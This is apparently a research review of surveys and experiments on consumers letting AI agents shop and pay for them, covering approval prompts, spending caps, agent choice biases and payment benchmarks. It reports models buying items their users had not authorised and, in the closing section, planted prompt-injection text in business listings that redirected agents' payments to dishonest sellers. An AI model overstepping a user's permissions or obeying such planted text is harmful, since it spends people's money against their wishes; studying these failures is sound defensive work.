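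Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. NORC interviewed 4,073 randomly selected adults between September 12 and October 16, 2025, online and by phone, in English and Spanish. NORC first explained that AI agents "can make decisions and take actions for you", then asked how comfortable people would be with an agent doing five things "without needing your approval each time". The share uncomfortable was 56% for switching to cheaper insurance or credit, 57% for moving money between accounts to avoid fees, 62% for trading investments, 64% for buying routine products or services, and 74% for applying for a loan or credit card.

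The 64% figure is the most relevant to shopping, but it is not directly comparable to SEON's 50%. Consumer Reports described an agent that notices the user is running low on something and buys more without being asked. In SEON's question, the user had requested the purchase, so one would expect less discomfort.

### Approval before payment

Three surveys asked about agents that buy without approval, and in each about a quarter of people were comfortable. In the Consumer Reports survey, 24% were comfortable with this for routine purchases and 12% were unsure. Visa (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults with the polling firm Morning Consult between January 29 and February 6, and 27% were comfortable letting AI spend money autonomously without limits. The research and advisory firm Forrester surveyed online adults in the US, UK and Canada in April and found that three-quarters were uncomfortable with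 an agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously, so at most a quarter were comfortable (*Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*).

Forrester's figure of three-quarters is higher than Consumer Reports' 64%, but the "unsure" answers may explain most of the gap. Among Consumer Reports respondents who gave a definite answer, 73% were uncomfortable (64 ÷ 88).

More surprisingly, Forrester and Visa got about the same answers, even though Forrester told people they could set spending limits and rules in advance and Visa's question ruled limits out. Limits may matter less than their designers hope. Or the British and Canadian respondents may have been warier than Americans, which would hide the effect of limits. Some people may also have decided as soon as they read the word "autonomously".

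Dropping the word "autonomously" changes the answer. In the same Visa survey, 38% were comfortable with AI "completing a purchase", 11 points more than the share who would let it spend without limits. Both answers came from the same sample in the same week, so the difference must come from the questions. Neither the "completing a purchase" question nor SEON's mentioned approval.

*Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Okta, which sells login and identity software. Only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. For most of the uses Okta listed, more than 50% were willing to let AI act if they could approve or undo the action. It would be useful to know which option mattered to people, since only approval prevents a bad purchase.

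People also seem more comfortable with AI making payments they have approved in advance. Randall (2026), in *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*, reports on a September survey of 2,000 US adults by FIS, a financial technology company, and the research firm Kantar. In the survey, 55% were comfortable with an AI assistant paying a recurring bill they had already approved, compared with 47% for sending money to another person or business. The bill is also a familiar amount going to a familiar company, so approval may not account for the whole eight-point difference.

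PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which covers 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, found the widest gap. In that survey, 44% would let an agent start a purchase if they approved it at the end, but only 6% would give an agent full autonomy.

In a survey of 1,026 Hong Kong consumers by the payment company Adyen, 45% were uneasy about AI completing a purchase even after they had reviewed and approved the product and price. *調查丨74%消費者曾使用AI助手提升購物體驗*, a Chinese-language report by the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), states that condition, but Adyen's headline version says only that 45% are uncomfortable letting AI complete a purchase. Digital Transactions (2026) describes a US and UK survey by another payments firm, Aevi, in which comfort "remains limited" even when the question is about a single checkout rather than AI managing payments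 in general.

### Card details

Two surveys asked about card details. Search Engine Land's *New data* reports a survey of 1,009 US consumers by the trend-tracking company Exploding Topics, in which 51% were at least somewhat uncomfortable with AI tools storing their card details. *Before they check out*, a survey of more than 1,750 Europeans by the payment company Ecommpay, found that 50.1% would not trust an agent with their card details.

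Neither question described a purchase, yet about as many people objected as in SEON's survey. The countries and samples differed, so the near-perfect match must be partly luck. Still, it is consistent with the idea that the phrase "credit card details" may have put off many of SEON's respondents.

People are more flexible when they can give partial access. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 35% would let an agent use their saved payment credentials. But when respondents were asked how much access to payment data they would give a merchant's AI features, only 20% chose none, while 41% would allow it purchase by purchase, 26% would allow limited continuous access and 13% would allow full access. The two questions are not exactly comparable, because the second is about a merchant's features rather than an agent. But purchase-by-purchase access is close to what a payment token limited to one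 $300 order provides, and the people who chose it might well have said they were uncomfortable if asked simply about an agent using their card.

### Spending caps

Exploding Topics also asked how much people would trust an AI to spend if they told it to buy something once the item became available. The user requests such a purchase, but the AI makes it autonomously. About 31% would allow no spending, 17% would set a cap of $20, and 21% a cap of $50. About 12% would allow more than $100. If the remaining 19% chose $100, we can calculate the share of people who would let the agent make a purchase at each price.

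| Price of the item | Share who would let the agent buy it without asking |
|---|---|
| $20 | 69% |
| $50 | 51% |
| $100 | 31% |
| More than $100 | 12% |

At $50, the sample is evenly split on whether to let the agent go ahead, and at $300, the price of the desk chair, at most 12% would. SEON's question apparently gave no price, so two respondents with the same attitude to agents could have given opposite answers if one imagined buying a bag of coffee and the other a television.

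The true figures for all adults are probably lower. People aged 30 to 44, the age group most open to agents in several other surveys, made up 43% of the Exploding Topics sample but make up roughly a quarter of US adults. Only 14% of the sample was over 60. Exploding Topics does not mention weighting in its published method.

In Visa's survey, 60% said they would not allow AI to spend any amount without approval, nearly double the 31% in the Exploding Topics survey. The younger sample explains some of the difference, but the wording of the question probably explains more. Exploding Topics asked about an item that might sell out, which is a good reason to skip approval, and Visa does not seem to have given people such a reason. Exploding Topics also listed dollar amounts, which nudges people towards choosing one.

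PYMNTS Intelligence also used a list and got a result similar to that of Exploding Topics. It offered eleven conditions under which an agent might order something automatically, such as a 24-hour cancellation window or a price falling below a set level, and 31% of Americans said they would never allow it. PYMNTS says that 61% of consumers across the three countries are "ready to let agents make purchases today" with the right safeguards and benefits. That figure apparently counts anyone who picked at least one condition. Only 22% picked the most popular one, the cancellation window.

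Europeans show the same pattern when asked about spending caps. Ecommpay's *Agentic commerce and consumer trust* reports that 21% of respondents would not let an agent spend anything, 44% would let it spend up to £100 or €100, and 6% would allow a single transaction above £500 or €500. British respondents were the most reluctant, with 32% refusing to let an agent spend anything.

### Questions that invite a yes

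A few surveys found majority support for agents that buy things. In Adyen's *Over Half of US Shoppers Would Trust AI To Shop* (2026), 51% of 2,000 Americans aged 16 and over were willing to let AI handle the whole shopping process, including the final purchase, once they had set their preferences. The 51% combines "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which researchers call acquiescence, so agree/disagree questions usually produce more support than questions about comfort.

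PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* measured interest in using agents, which is weaker than the "yes" in its title. Of the 2,299 US adults surveyed, 70% were interested in using agents for travel planning and 69% in handing over subscriptions, grocery shopping and meal planning. Among interested consumers, 49% would let an agent complete both routine and larger purchases. If 70% of adults were interested, that would be about 34% of all adults (0.70 × 0.49), close to the 38% in Visa's survey who were comfortable with AI completing a purchase. By June, PYMNTS had published a nearly opposite headline, *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026), based on a May survey in which most people were reluctant to hand over final decisions when the stakes were higher.

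An earlier Visa survey prepared its respondents more thoroughly. For *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025), Visa polled 1,600 Americans aged 18 to 65 who shopped online every month and had a payment card. It showed them a video of AI helping someone shop for groceries, electronics, travel and a birthday gift, and then reported a 61% "replacement" rate for online checkout. The checkout tasks it lists as replaced are adding items to the cart, entering shipping information and applying discounts, all of which a person could delegate while still wanting to place the order themselves.

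### Riskified's apparent fall in comfort

Riskified, like SEON, sells fraud prevention to online merchants. Riskified's *Global Study* (2025) found that 70% of shoppers surveyed in September and October were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent making purchases for them. The next April, Riskified (2026) announced that 55% were not comfortable and that comfort with deeper AI involvement "appears to be declining". Taken at face value, the comfortable share fell from 70% to 45% or less in about half a year.

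BriefGlance's *AI Shopping Adoption Stalls as Consumer Trust in Autonomous Transactions Plummets* misreports the second figure, saying that 55% of consumers are comfortable with agents making purchases. Riskified's own release says 55% are "not comfortable", both in its list of findings and in the text.

The change in countries is a bigger problem. The first survey covered 5,400 people in the US, the UK, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, Australia, China, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The second covered 1,000 people in the US and 1,000 in the UK. Both included only people aged 18 to 64 who had recently bought something online.

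Riskified does not say how many people in the first survey came from each country. If the nine countries had equal samples, comfort in the US and UK could already have been 45% in the autumn, with the other seven averaging 77%, or it could have been 60%, with the others averaging 73%. Comfort in the US and UK may therefore have fallen a lot since then or not at all.

An average above 70% in the other seven countries is plausible. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 9% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 12% in Brazil would never allow automatic ordering, compared with 31% in the US. The evidence for Singapore is harder to interpret. Fintech News Singapore's *44% of Singaporeans Would Allow an AI Agent to Shop for Them*, about research by the payment company Worldpay, reports that a further 41% were open to the idea once they understood it better. It is unclear whether those people would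 call themselves "somewhat comfortable". Adyen's *Higher Spending Reshapes Singapore Retail* (2026) found that 72% of Singaporeans had used AI assistants to help with shopping, about double the 35% Adyen found in the US a few months earlier.

The wording may have changed as well. "At least somewhat comfortable" implies a scale with several levels, and Riskified does not publish the scale for either survey. If the second survey had a neutral option, "not comfortable" might include people who chose it.

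Another sign that the two samples are not comparable is that Riskified's figure for AI use in shopping also fell, from 73% to 61.5%, while other surveys showed Americans using AI more. The two AI questions were not identical, but a change of countries would explain why both figures dropped. Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026) compares the 70% with the 55% without mentioning the change of countries. Riskified could settle the matter by publishing the American results from both surveys.

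### The surveys side by side

The table lists the questions roughly in order of how much freedom they gave the agent, from most to least, with more general questions last. Text in quotation marks is wording from the questionnaires, and the rest is based on descriptions by the sponsors or reporters.

| Sponsor | Dates | Country and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Sept. 12–Oct. 16, 2025 | US, 4,073 | Buying "routine products or services when it notices I'm running low", "without needing your approval each time" | 64% uncomfortable |
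| Visa, with Morning Consult | Jan. 29–Feb. 6, 2026 | US, 2,000 | Spending money autonomously without limits | 27% comfortable |
| Visa, with Morning Consult | Jan. 29–Feb. 6, 2026 | US, 2,000 | Spending any amount without approval | 60% would not allow it |
| Forrester | April 2026 | US, UK and Canada, size not given | Completing a purchase and paying autonomously, with limits and rules set in advance | About 75% uncomfortable |
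| Exploding Topics, in Search Engine Land | 2026 | US, 1,009 | Most the AI could spend on an item the user told it to buy when available | 31% nothing; 12% over $100 |
| PYMNTS Intelligence, for Visa Acceptance Solutions | March 2026 | US part of a 5,241-person survey | Ordering automatically under any of eleven conditions | 31% never |
| Adyen | Nov. 21–Dec. 3, 2025 | US, 2,000 | Handling all shopping, including the final purchase, once preferences are set | 51% agree |
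| Visa, with Morning Consult | Jan. 29–Feb. 6, 2026 | US, 2,000 | Completing a purchase | 38% comfortable |
| Riskified | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Nine countries, 5,400 | Agents making purchases on the user's behalf | 70% at least somewhat comfortable |
| Riskified | First quarter of 2026 | US and UK, 2,000 | Agents making purchases on the user's behalf | 55% not comfortable |
| FIS, in Randall | Sept. 16–30, 2026 | US, 2,000 | Paying a recurring bill the user had pre-approved | 55% comfortable |
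| Exploding Topics, in Search Engine Land | 2026 | US, 1,009 | AI tools storing card details | 51% uncomfortable |
| Okta, in Pogorelec | Published 2026 | North America, size not given | Making final decisions and acting, or handling routine tasks | 37% ready |
| PYMNTS | Published January 2026 | US, 2,299 | Interest in using agents for groceries and meal planning | 69% interested |

### Whether results follow the sponsor

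The results only loosely match the commercial interests of the organizations that published them. Companies that sell fraud prevention have a reason to publish evidence that consumers are worried, while payment companies have a reason to publish evidence that consumers are willing. But Forrester and Consumer Reports found the most discomfort, and neither sells fraud software. SEON and Riskified, which do, reported 50% and 55%. Forrester does sell advice to companies facing this sort of problem, and its article ends by offering clients a session.

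The sponsor seems to make little difference when surveys use similar questions. In the Consumer Reports survey, 24% were comfortable with autonomous buying, compared with 27% in Visa's. For letting AI freeze a suspicious charge or account, the figures were 62% in the Consumer Reports survey and 57% in the one by FIS, which sells technology to banks. Results differ more when the wording does. FIS found that 40% were comfortable with AI applying for a loan or credit card, but only about 15% were comfortable with the agent Consumer Reports described, which decides by itself that the user might need more credit.

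These comparisons are few and rough, because the samples differ. But if sponsors strongly influenced the results, a consumer organization's survey and a card network's ought to differ widely, and on autonomous buying they differ by three points.

The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the choice of question, and Forestell (2026) is the most obvious example. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, writes that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% do when Visa secures the transaction. The Harris Poll asked about 1,030 people the payment question for each brand it tested, but Forestell reports no other brand's result. A bank or a rival card network might have produced the same increase. The figure was 35% in the Morning Consult survey, which asked about AI systems enabled by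 payment networks in general.

Sponsors also choose which options to compare. Visa found that 36% trusted banks, 35% payment networks and 28% independent agents. Riskified, whose customers are merchants, found general AI tools slightly ahead of retailers' own sites and apps as places to use an agent, by 31% to 27%. Each list includes the sponsor's own line of business, and neither compares banks with retailers.

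A sponsor can often use either answer. Riskified, for example, sells products that suit both. In 2025 it reported widespread comfort and warned merchants to expect more disputes and chargebacks as agents spread. In 2026 it reported discomfort and told merchants to build the security that would win shoppers over.

Some published results are awkward for the companies that paid for them. Visa reported that 60% of respondents would not let an agent spend anything without their approval. In the survey that PYMNTS Intelligence ran for Visa's subsidiary, certification of the agent by a trusted network or brand ranked last among eleven possible safeguards, at 22%.

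### Age and experience with AI

Older people are consistently the least willing to let AI manage or spend their money. In the FIS survey, 61% of Millennials and 58% of Gen Z adults were ready to hand day-to-day money management to an AI assistant, compared with 33% of Gen X, 11% of people aged 62 to 69 and 3% of those aged 70 or more. In Europe, 36% of Ecommpay's respondents aged 55 and over would not let an agent spend anything, compared with 13% of those aged 25 to 34.

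The youngest adults are not always the most willing, though. In Adyen's US survey, 59% of Millennials would let AI make the final purchase, compared with 48% of Gen Z and 55% of Gen X. The 11-point gap between Millennials and Gen Z is close to the 13-point gap in SEON's answers about credit cards. The 3-point gap in the FIS survey is small enough to be chance. Adyen and SEON asked about purchases, while FIS asked about managing money, so the results somewhat support the idea that Gen Z's wariness is about buying things. However, Adyen's sample included 16- and 17-year-olds, few of whom would have had a credit card. In the Exploding Topics survey, more than a third of 18-to-29-year-olds were "very uncomfortable" with AI tools storing their card details.

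Experience with AI makes an even larger difference in that survey. Among the most frequent AI shoppers, 51% were very comfortable with stored card details, compared with 19% of monthly users, 7% of occasional users and 1% of people who did not use AI to shop. SEON did not publish weekly users' answers to the card question, but if those users resemble frequent AI shoppers, fewer than half are uncomfortable. SEON's weekly users may not resemble that group closely, since people who shop with AI every week have already decided to trust it with part of their shopping.

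Even among those who shop with AI weekly, about 52% would cap autonomous spending at $50 or less, and only 21% of the most frequent AI shoppers would allow more than $100.

Consumer Reports found a much weaker link between experience with AI and comfort with it. It defined AI users as the 55% of adults who had given an AI tool an instruction in the past three months. Users were far more comfortable than non-users with AI giving driving directions, but hardly more comfortable with financial companies using AI. Only 6% of users and 4% of non-users were very comfortable with an algorithm setting their car insurance premium from driving data. Consumer Reports did not publish this comparison for agents. Its definition of a user also includes people who tried a chatbot once. An insurer's algorithm works for the insurer, so a person could dislike it and still trust a shopping agent.

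None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot separate the effect of experience with AI from the tendency of trusting people to try it sooner.

### Whom people blame

Most people hold the supplier of the agent responsible, but the size of the majority depends on the answer options. When Riskified asked who was responsible for unauthorized or mistaken purchases made by AI, 51% chose the AI platform, 23% the retailer or brand and 19% themselves. Forrester's respondents also expected the AI platform to take responsibility for an agent's mistakes, but they were not confident that anyone would protect them.

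Consumer Reports asked who would be responsible if an agent provided by a financial company made a harmful financial decision without the customer's specific approval. Only 6% put most of the responsibility on the technology company that built the agent, while 33% blamed the financial company. People seem to blame whichever firm gave them the agent, which would explain why the 6% figure seems to contradict the other surveys.

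Consumer Reports also let people say that it depends. A quarter said either the financial company or the technology company, depending on which was more at fault, and 14% said it could be either company or the customer. Another 15% were unsure. SEON's published answers include no such middle options, and some of the 65% who chose the agent company might have picked one if offered. Only 6% in the Consumer Reports survey thought the customer alone should bear most of the responsibility.

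### Which safeguards people want

Access to a human is at or near the top of every list. In the Consumer Reports survey, 47% said they would be more comfortable if they could speak to a person at any time to override or stop the agent. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 40% wanted human support if a purchase went wrong. FIS asked people for their top three conditions, and 56% chose a human who could review and override decisions, just behind a refund guarantee at 58%. SEON's respondents put human support first.

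Below that, approving each action (45%), full reimbursement for mistakes (44%), an easy way to undo actions (43%) and a right to dispute them (42%) were so close in the Consumer Reports survey that a repeat could easily reorder them. Regulation by a government agency was well behind at 23%. Consumer Reports lobbies for consumer protection laws, so that result does not especially help its case.

Riskified found that 74% expected safeguards such as a fingerprint or one-time password for every transaction, a much higher figure than any on these lists. In SEON's survey, 39% said strong identity verification would increase their trust. But people can expect a check without it increasing their trust. They are used to confirming payments with a fingerprint and may see it as the least a company should do.

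A quarter of the Consumer Reports sample said nothing would make them comfortable with agents making financial decisions, and 31% of the Americans in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey said no conditions would make them comfortable with autonomous agents. The equivalent figure in the SEON survey was 23%.

In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 28% wanted to be able to set spending limits, which feature heavily in the payment industry's plans, while 37% wanted to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects standing limits to eventually replace approval, which would leave users with the less popular of the two safeguards.

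## What experiments show about delegated buying

Surveys can show which safeguards people prefer, but not whether the safeguards work. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested several of them directly. In some experiments, researchers observed how people reacted when an agent shopped for them. In others, they put agents in simulated shops and changed one thing at a time, such as a price or a product's position on the page. The tests of agents relate to four things people may fear when they give an agent their card: theft, the wrong item, a poor price and leaked data.

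### Algorithm aversion

People were reluctant to rely on software long before AI agents could shop. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", a tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when people's own errors are larger or more frequent. People who have not yet seen an algorithm's results are usually willing to use it, according to *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* in Knowledge at Wharton.

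If shopping works the same way, survey answers may be too favorable to agents, because probably few of SEON's respondents had ever had an agent buy them the wrong item.

The same researchers later reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. People with money at stake were considerably more likely to choose an algorithm's forecasts over their own if they could adjust the algorithm's, even if only slightly, and they performed better as a result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) closely replicated the effect and suggests that a sense of control may matter more than seeing how the algorithm works.

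People can also trust algorithms too much. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Banker and Khetani in which consumers relied too heavily on algorithmic recommendations and made worse purchases. It also cites a review that found more aversion to algorithms among older people and women, the groups most uncomfortable in SEON's survey. But accepting a forecast or recommendation is a smaller step than letting software place an order.

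### When the agent acts instead of recommending

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) comes closer to an agent purchase. In the study, 72 adults each completed three tasks with a chat assistant in a mock shop, where nobody paid for anything. In some tasks the assistant only recommended a product, and the participant did the clicking. In others it filled the cart, applied any coupon, chose the shipping and went to the final review page, and the participant could undo or change its choices. The researchers also gave one randomly chosen group a preview of each action and a short reason for it, while the other group got only brief statements.

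Without the preview, people trusted the assistant 0.35 points less on a five-point scale when it acted than when it only recommended. They also felt 0.61 points less in control and 0.75 points more uneasy, but they finished about 26 seconds sooner on tasks that otherwise took about three minutes. The odds that they reversed one of the assistant's choices were about three times as high, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9.

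The preview raised trust in the acting assistant by 1.51 points, making it more trusted than the assistant that only recommended, and removed the loss of perceived control. People were still more uneasy when the assistant acted, and the preview did not reliably reduce how often they reversed its choices. So they seem to have trusted the assistant more while still using their own judgment.

The exact sizes of these effects may not be reliable. The paper gives its scales as 1 to 5 but reports an average of 5.18 on one, which is impossible. The analysis also excluded four people who failed a check on whether the experimental conditions had worked as intended, which could make the effects look larger.

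The experiment only partly confirms the earlier findings about control. Participants could undo the assistant's actions in every task where it acted, so there was no comparison group without an undo button. The experiment does show that an explanation can offset much of the discomfort, at least in a laboratory.

Other research also suggests that people dislike losing the choice itself. The University at Buffalo (2026) describes a study in which people booking travel deliberately picked trips that did not match their stated preferences after learning that their choices could be predicted. *Substitutive and augmentative delegation in genAI-assisted shopping* (Meng, Mahapatra and Xiao, 2026) compared four samples, 400 people in all, at different stages of a purchase. Mixed feelings were stronger when people were discovering and comparing products than when they were buying. This does not necessarily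 mean that people were more comfortable at the checkout, because someone who firmly objects to letting AI pay would not have mixed feelings.

### How well people use an approval prompt

The main consumer agents ask for approval before paying, which protects users only if they refuse purchases they don't want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US adults without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, including two purchases, went beyond what the user had asked for.

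One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Action the user had not requested | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose agent had an AI reviewer | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
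|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Even among people who decided on every action, about a third approved each unrequested purchase. These approvals may not have been mistakes, because travel insurance is reasonable to buy before a trip and nobody was spending their own money. Still, an agent that proposes extras could evidently sell many of them through an approval prompt.

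Setting rules in advance did not help. For spending, 31 of the 35 people in the rules group chose "ask", which postponed the decision. The group blocked about 40% of all unrequested actions, compared with 60% among people who decided on every action. Those who set rules may have felt they had already done the checking. Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited only for the rules group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

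Enforcing rules also depends on software that identifies which actions they cover. Yan built a separate program to sort agents' tools into categories. When a simulated user banned a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

### Which purchases people would hand over

People's willingness to let an agent buy without approval depends on the purchase. For *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to imagine themselves as a particular shopper and read short descriptions of clothes and hotel stays. For each one, participants chose whether an agent could buy automatically, had to ask first or could not buy at all. The researchers varied the price, return policy, time pressure, how well the item suited the shopper, and how much evidence there was on a point that mattered to the shopper, such as whether a shoe ran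 narrow.

Even in the most favorable case, where the item suited the shopper, the evidence was good, the price was normal and the shop accepted returns, only 26 of 63 answers (41%) allowed an automatic purchase. When the price was suspiciously low and the seller was new and unrated, 15 of 62 (24%) did, and the share refusing the purchase outright rose from 6% to 39%. People agreed most about the importance of returns, and least about price and fit.

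Fifteen people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, cannot represent the US public. But their answers show how much a survey leaves unanswered when it omits the price, the seller and the return policy, as SEON's apparently did.

Shimizu and colleagues gave the same cases to sixteen AI models. They told the models that the user had delegated the purchase and wanted to be contacted only when necessary. When a participant had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models made it anyway 39% to 87% of the time. Adding a list of that participant's own rules lowered the range to 11% to 48%. The researchers had derived the rules from answers to the same cases, so rules that a user wrote for future purchases would probably work less well.

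Spending limits worked far better. When an item cost 20% more than the user's stated limit, the models bought it only about 0.4% of the time. Price made little difference below the limit unless the instructions called for caution. If the limit were $300, the models would be about as likely to buy at $270 as at $36.

The models were much less careful about returns. With the most permissive instructions, they held back from only 17% of final-sale clothing purchases and 10% of nonrefundable hotel bookings. Agent companies could fix this fairly easily by requiring approval whenever a sale is final. None of these experiments tested the refund guarantee that FIS's respondents ranked above human review, so it is unclear whether one would make people delegate more.

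### How an agent chooses from a page of products

Tests in mock shops give some support to the fear of getting the wrong item or a poor price. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shop page with eight products in two rows of four. They gave agents general requests, such as finding a good office lamp for a typical person. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels across hundreds of versions of each page.

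They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal. In their model, a product's chance of selection is exp(*U*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) for all eight products, where *U* is the product's total appeal. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5% of the time, but the published estimates imply quite different rates.

| AI model (2025) | Most favored position | Chance of selection | Least favored position | Chance of selection |
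|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Those agents would have been about equally likely to pick a $300 chair in the top row or the same chair at about $150 directly below it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the move offset a price increase of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

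Labels also affected the agents' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. The agents responded sensibly to prices and ratings, and their sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. But when otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest one about 9% of the time.

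Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In a quarter of the tests, the new description produced a statistically significant gain in sales, with the largest nearly 24 percentage points. A shopper could end up with the product that has better marketing copy instead of the one that suits them best.

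A precise request reduces the risk. The newest models in the experiment made almost no errors when the user specified a budget, color or brand. A request for "a decent desk chair" leaves far more to the agent's biases than a request for a black chair under $300.

These results are for 2025 models, and the details have probably changed, since the researchers found that a single update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. But models still seem to favor some options because of their position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures the effect of marketing cues as the extra price they can offset, found a strong bias towards the first option.

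### Taking the first offer

An agent may do no better when it can contact sellers itself. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid for one.

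The researchers scored each purchase as *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. If a customer requires outdoor seating and values the dinner at $40, an $18 dinner outdoors scores 22 and a $15 dinner indoors scores −15. The rule is strict, since most people would get some value from the indoor dinner, but it penalizes an agent that saves money by buying the wrong thing.

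The strongest models came close to the best possible total score when they received the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 also lowered the total score, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. In real purchases, this would matter most for services that need a quote, since ordinary products already have a listed price.

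### Overcharges and repeat charges

Newer models can handle payments much more reliably than older ones, but they differ widely from one another. In November 2026, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks. The agents bought data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and paid small amounts of real money in a digital currency worth one dollar per unit. They had to stay within a budget, avoid the sellers' traps and submit an accurate expense report.

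Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the 80 tasks and never overpaid or broke the budget. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 93% to 100%, so their true failure rate could be close to zero or as high as several purchases in every hundred.

Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap. When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's listed price. A simple program could catch these mistakes by checking each charge against past receipts and the price list.

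The models behind the average differed sharply, even those from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received for a repeat payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Shoppers who do not know which model runs their agent cannot tell which of these results applies.

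BlockRun developed the test and also runs the gateway the agents used to reach the AI models, so it has a commercial interest in agent payments. It ran each task only once per model. Buying a data file for a fraction of a cent is also simpler than buying a chair, because the buyer doesn't have to wait for delivery or consider comfort.

### Whether users notice a worse deal

Approval and refunds are of limited use if people can't tell that they have paid too much. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. The 69 volunteers told the AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the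 goods in person.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which nobody exchanged any goods. In two of these, it randomly gave each person an agent based on either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents paid $2.45 less than Haiku agents when buying and got $2.68 more when selling. The average price across all the markets was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer roughly 12% of the average price.

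The participants did not seem to notice the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices.

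Of the volunteers, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but they worked for an AI company and were probably more enthusiastic than most shoppers. One of the agents bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

An agent company might also steer users on purpose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,012 participants. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored e-books got many more people to select them than ordinary placement in search results did. But when participants could exchange their book for $1, there was no significant difference in how many kept it. The chatbot clearly changed what people chose, but there is less evidence that it left them with a book they didn't want.

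### Prompt injection, theft and leaked data

Prompt injection could turn a poor choice into theft. Bansal and colleagues tested a milder and a stronger form of it by letting some businesses plant instructions to agents in their own descriptions, then measured how many payments those businesses received.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the planted text almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, although the stronger form had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. The planted text often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that advertised fake awards or invented customer reviews.

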